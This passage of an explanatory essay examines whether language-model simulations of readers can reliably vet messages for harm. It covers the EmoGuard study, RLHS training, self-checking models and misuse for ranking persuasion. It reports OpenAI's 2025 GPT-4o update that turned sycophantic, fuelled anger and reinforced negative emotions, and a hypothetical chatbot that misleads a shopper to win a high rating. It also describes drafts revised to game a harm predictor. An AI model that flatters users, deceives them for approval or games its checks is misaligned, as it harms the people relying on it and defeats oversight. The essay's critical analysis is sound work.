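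The rates compare each patient only with its own earlier score. Measuring a treatment effect would also require patients who had talked to a neutral chatbot. Random drift alone would raise nearly half of the scores, so the rates for depression and psychosis are not in themselves evidence that the characters did harm. The rates for delusions are much too high to be random drift, but GPT-4o might give a patient with delusions a higher score after any long conversation about those beliefs.

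Qiu and colleagues also built a safeguard called EmoGuard. After every three turns, it checks the conversation for distress and distorted thinking and advises the character on how to continue. They tested it on two combinations of character and style that had performed poorly. The share of conversations with a meaningful rise in depression fell to zero in both, from 9.4% in one and 4.2% in the other.

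However, these combinations had scored 29.2% and 8.3% in the first experiment. In the second, their scores were lower by about two thirds and one half, respectively, even without EmoGuard. Scores often fall like this when researchers retest only the worst results from a small sample. EmoGuard may still have helped, but it is hard to judge how much when the rates are this unstable.

No real users took part in either experiment. Simulated patients were used to show the harm, to provide feedback for improving the safeguard, and to test whether it worked. If GPT-4o simulates depressed people inaccurately, EmoGuard was trained to protect people who differ from real patients. Qiu and colleagues call for real-world validation and expert evaluation, which would be necessary before anyone relied on such a safeguard.

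Researchers have compared simulated users with real ones for milder reactions. In one test, 27 language models guessed how 1,511 people would react to social media posts. The online game *Can you out-predict the AI?* is based on this test and lets visitors try to do better. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* covers the same kind of task, and its title states the result.

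Modest accuracy could be useful for choosing between posts, but it gives little reason to trust a forecast of rare harm. Even a large test of everyday reactions can't show whether such forecasts are accurate, because among 1,511 people, a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 would be expected to affect only one or two. The models in the game made 6.85 million predictions, but more predictions about the same people don't add cases of harm.

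### Harmful messages that people like

A check can also fail because it measures the wrong reaction. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

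OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests were generally good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dismissed their doubts. The company went with the users' reactions and released the update.

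Those reactions were also part of the cause. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and it believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) on his blog, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

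This check evaluated a whole model rather than a single message, and it used real people, so it isn't evidence that simulated readers give wrong answers. But a simulation that predicted the users' ratings perfectly would have led to the same decision. People may enjoy a message that confirms their worst suspicions about a friend and, a week later, regret acting on it. A pre-send check that predicts only whether the reader will like a message would pass this one.

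OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems of this kind even when trials with users look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to the judgement of people who try out the model. The equivalent for a single message would be to hold it back if a colleague is uneasy about it, even if the predicted ratings are high.

*RLHS* (2025) addresses the same problem during training. Companies usually train chatbots partly by having people or other models rate the chatbots' answers and then making highly rated answers more likely. In this method, before rating an answer, the raters see a simulation of what happens after the user acts on it.

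Suppose a shopper asks whether a laptop can run a particular game, and the chatbot wrongly says it can. The shopper is pleased and gives the answer a high rating. If the shopper first saw a simulated future in which the game won't start, the rating would be low.

In simulations of three kinds of advice and in experiments with people, the method left users better off than training on immediate reactions did, and they remained highly satisfied. This suggests that asking about later consequences can help. But *RLHS* warns that a simple simulation may not be enough when an outcome depends on many steps. It is also relatively easy to establish whether a laptop runs a game. The consequences of a distressing letter depend on who reads it, so simulating them would itself require an uncertain prediction about a person.

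### When a model checks its own work

A language model that checks its own message may miss the same problem it missed when writing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts would hurt the reader. If the checker misses 10% of harmful drafts, independently of what the writer missed, it lets one through on average. But if it misses everything the writer missed, all ten get through, and the check has made the sender more confident in them.

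A second model from another company may not catch the first model's mistakes, because different companies' models often seem to make similar ones, as they did in Verasight's simulated poll and on the ChangeMyView arguments. In *EmoAgent*, GPT-4o played both the patients and the psychologist who worked out why they had got worse, so any mistaken idea it has about depression could have appeared in both the symptoms and the explanation.

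The checker's reasons may also be more convincing than they should be. A fluent explanation of why a grieving reader will find a letter comforting isn't evidence that the reader will. Bickley cites a warning by the scholars Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett about "illusions of understanding", in which people overestimate what they understand because a system's output looks insightful.

A second look can still help, because a model may catch something on review that it ignored while drafting. It is more likely to help if the checker has information that the writer didn't, such as a note that the patient has recently lost a relative. A sender could measure how much it helps by mixing messages known to have upset people with ones that didn't, and counting how many of each the checker flags.

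### Writing to please the predictor

A check becomes less reliable when the writer keeps revising until a draft passes, because some revisions lower the harm the model predicts without making the message less harmful.

The same thing happens on a small scale when a sender picks the best of several drafts. Each draft's predicted harm is its true harm plus an error. Suppose the two are unrelated across drafts, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. With ten drafts, the one with the lowest predicted harm will look about 2.2 points better than the average draft. Its true harm will be only about 1.1 points lower, because the sender has partly selected for a favourable error. That draft is still the best choice, but a sender who compares its predicted harm with a safety limit will think it is safer than it is.

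A language model that rewrites a draft hundreds of times can do worse than this, because it can learn which phrases lower the predicted harm. If the checking model favours warm, generic wording, as models sometimes did in *HEART*, repeated revision could fill a letter with sympathetic stock phrases without improving how it words the hurtful news. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings was a similar case, but with real reactions instead of predicted ones.

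The sender can limit the damage by comparing only a few drafts, or by checking the chosen draft with a method that wasn't used to choose it. Ratings from a dozen real readers are a good choice for this check, because the writer hasn't been able to adapt the draft to them. For mass mailings, the sender can also send the message to a small random group first and look for complaints and other signs of distress before sending the rest. Neither the ratings nor the trial mailing is likely to reveal a harm as rare as 1 in 1,000.

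### Using the same tool to do harm

A model that can find the least harmful message in a set can also find the most harmful one. Bickley worries about this risk in the vaccination-post test. Many safeguards are designed to stop a model from writing dangerous content, but a person who already has a hundred misleading posts only needs the model to choose among them. Bickley suggests that systems may also need protections against people who use them to rank, improve or target harmful persuasion.

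Such protections are hard to design, because a health agency might make almost the same request. To decide which posts to answer first, it could ask which of a hundred would most discourage vaccination. The wording alone may not show which kind of user is asking.

Models are better at ranking messages by the reactions they will cause than at predicting how strong those reactions will be or how extreme they can get. At present, they may therefore be more useful for choosing harmful messages than for certifying harmless ones. Someone spreading misinformation needs only a rough ranking, since they can send several posts and lose little if one fails. A careful sender checking that a message is safe needs to know how strong and how extreme the reactions will be, because one mistake can hurt somebody.

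The risk of misuse is not a reason for careful senders to stop using predictions. People who want to spread harmful messages could already test them on real audiences, and a hospital that stopped checking its own messages wouldn't make that any harder. But a company that offers predictions to the public has to consider both careful and malicious users, and low cost makes the service more attractive to both.

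### When simulated readers are acceptable

*Fake Plastic Voters* (2026), by Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab and his team, proposes conditions for political parties that want to use simulated readers instead of focus groups, which are small guided discussions with voters. Novelli explained the conditions in an interview with Karpas, *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026).

Under the rules, whether the party may use simulated voters depends first on its purpose. It shouldn't use them to learn how people feel about a subject or to make sense of politics, because a simulation lacks the silences, embarrassment and body language of a real discussion. It may use them to help make decisions, such as when it tests a message, depending on how risky the decision is and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones.

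The risk of relying on simulated voters depends partly on whether a political party can undo the decision. Novelli puts brainstorming within the party at close to zero risk. Deciding whether to enter an alliance is at the high end, and he thinks a party should never base that decision on simulated voters.

Asking an ordinary chatbot to invent a voter is the least realistic option. Novelli says that language models imitate average behaviour well but reproduce outliers badly, and outliers matter in politics because they influence other people. A digital twin is the closest copy, but it raises the most legal and computational problems. He prefers a middle option, a simulated population that matches the real one's mix of characteristics without copying any individual.

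These rules apply fairly well to pre-send checks. A message is easy to change until somebody sends it, so using a simulation to compare early drafts carries little risk if a person reviews the final version. But a hospital can't take back a letter about a cancer diagnosis after sending it, and the harm could be severe, so under these rules no simulated reaction should be enough to approve the letter.

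A simulation may resemble the real readers but predict their reactions poorly. Digital twins are built to resemble particular people, but in the study by Peng and colleagues, that resemblance made predictions on new questions only slightly more accurate. A simulated population can also match the real one's ages and incomes and still include nobody who has had a miscarriage. A sender should check how accurate the model's past predictions were for similar messages and similar readers, including those who reacted badly. Without such a record, the maternity service can use a simulation to improve its wording, but it still needs the midwife and an up-to-date list.
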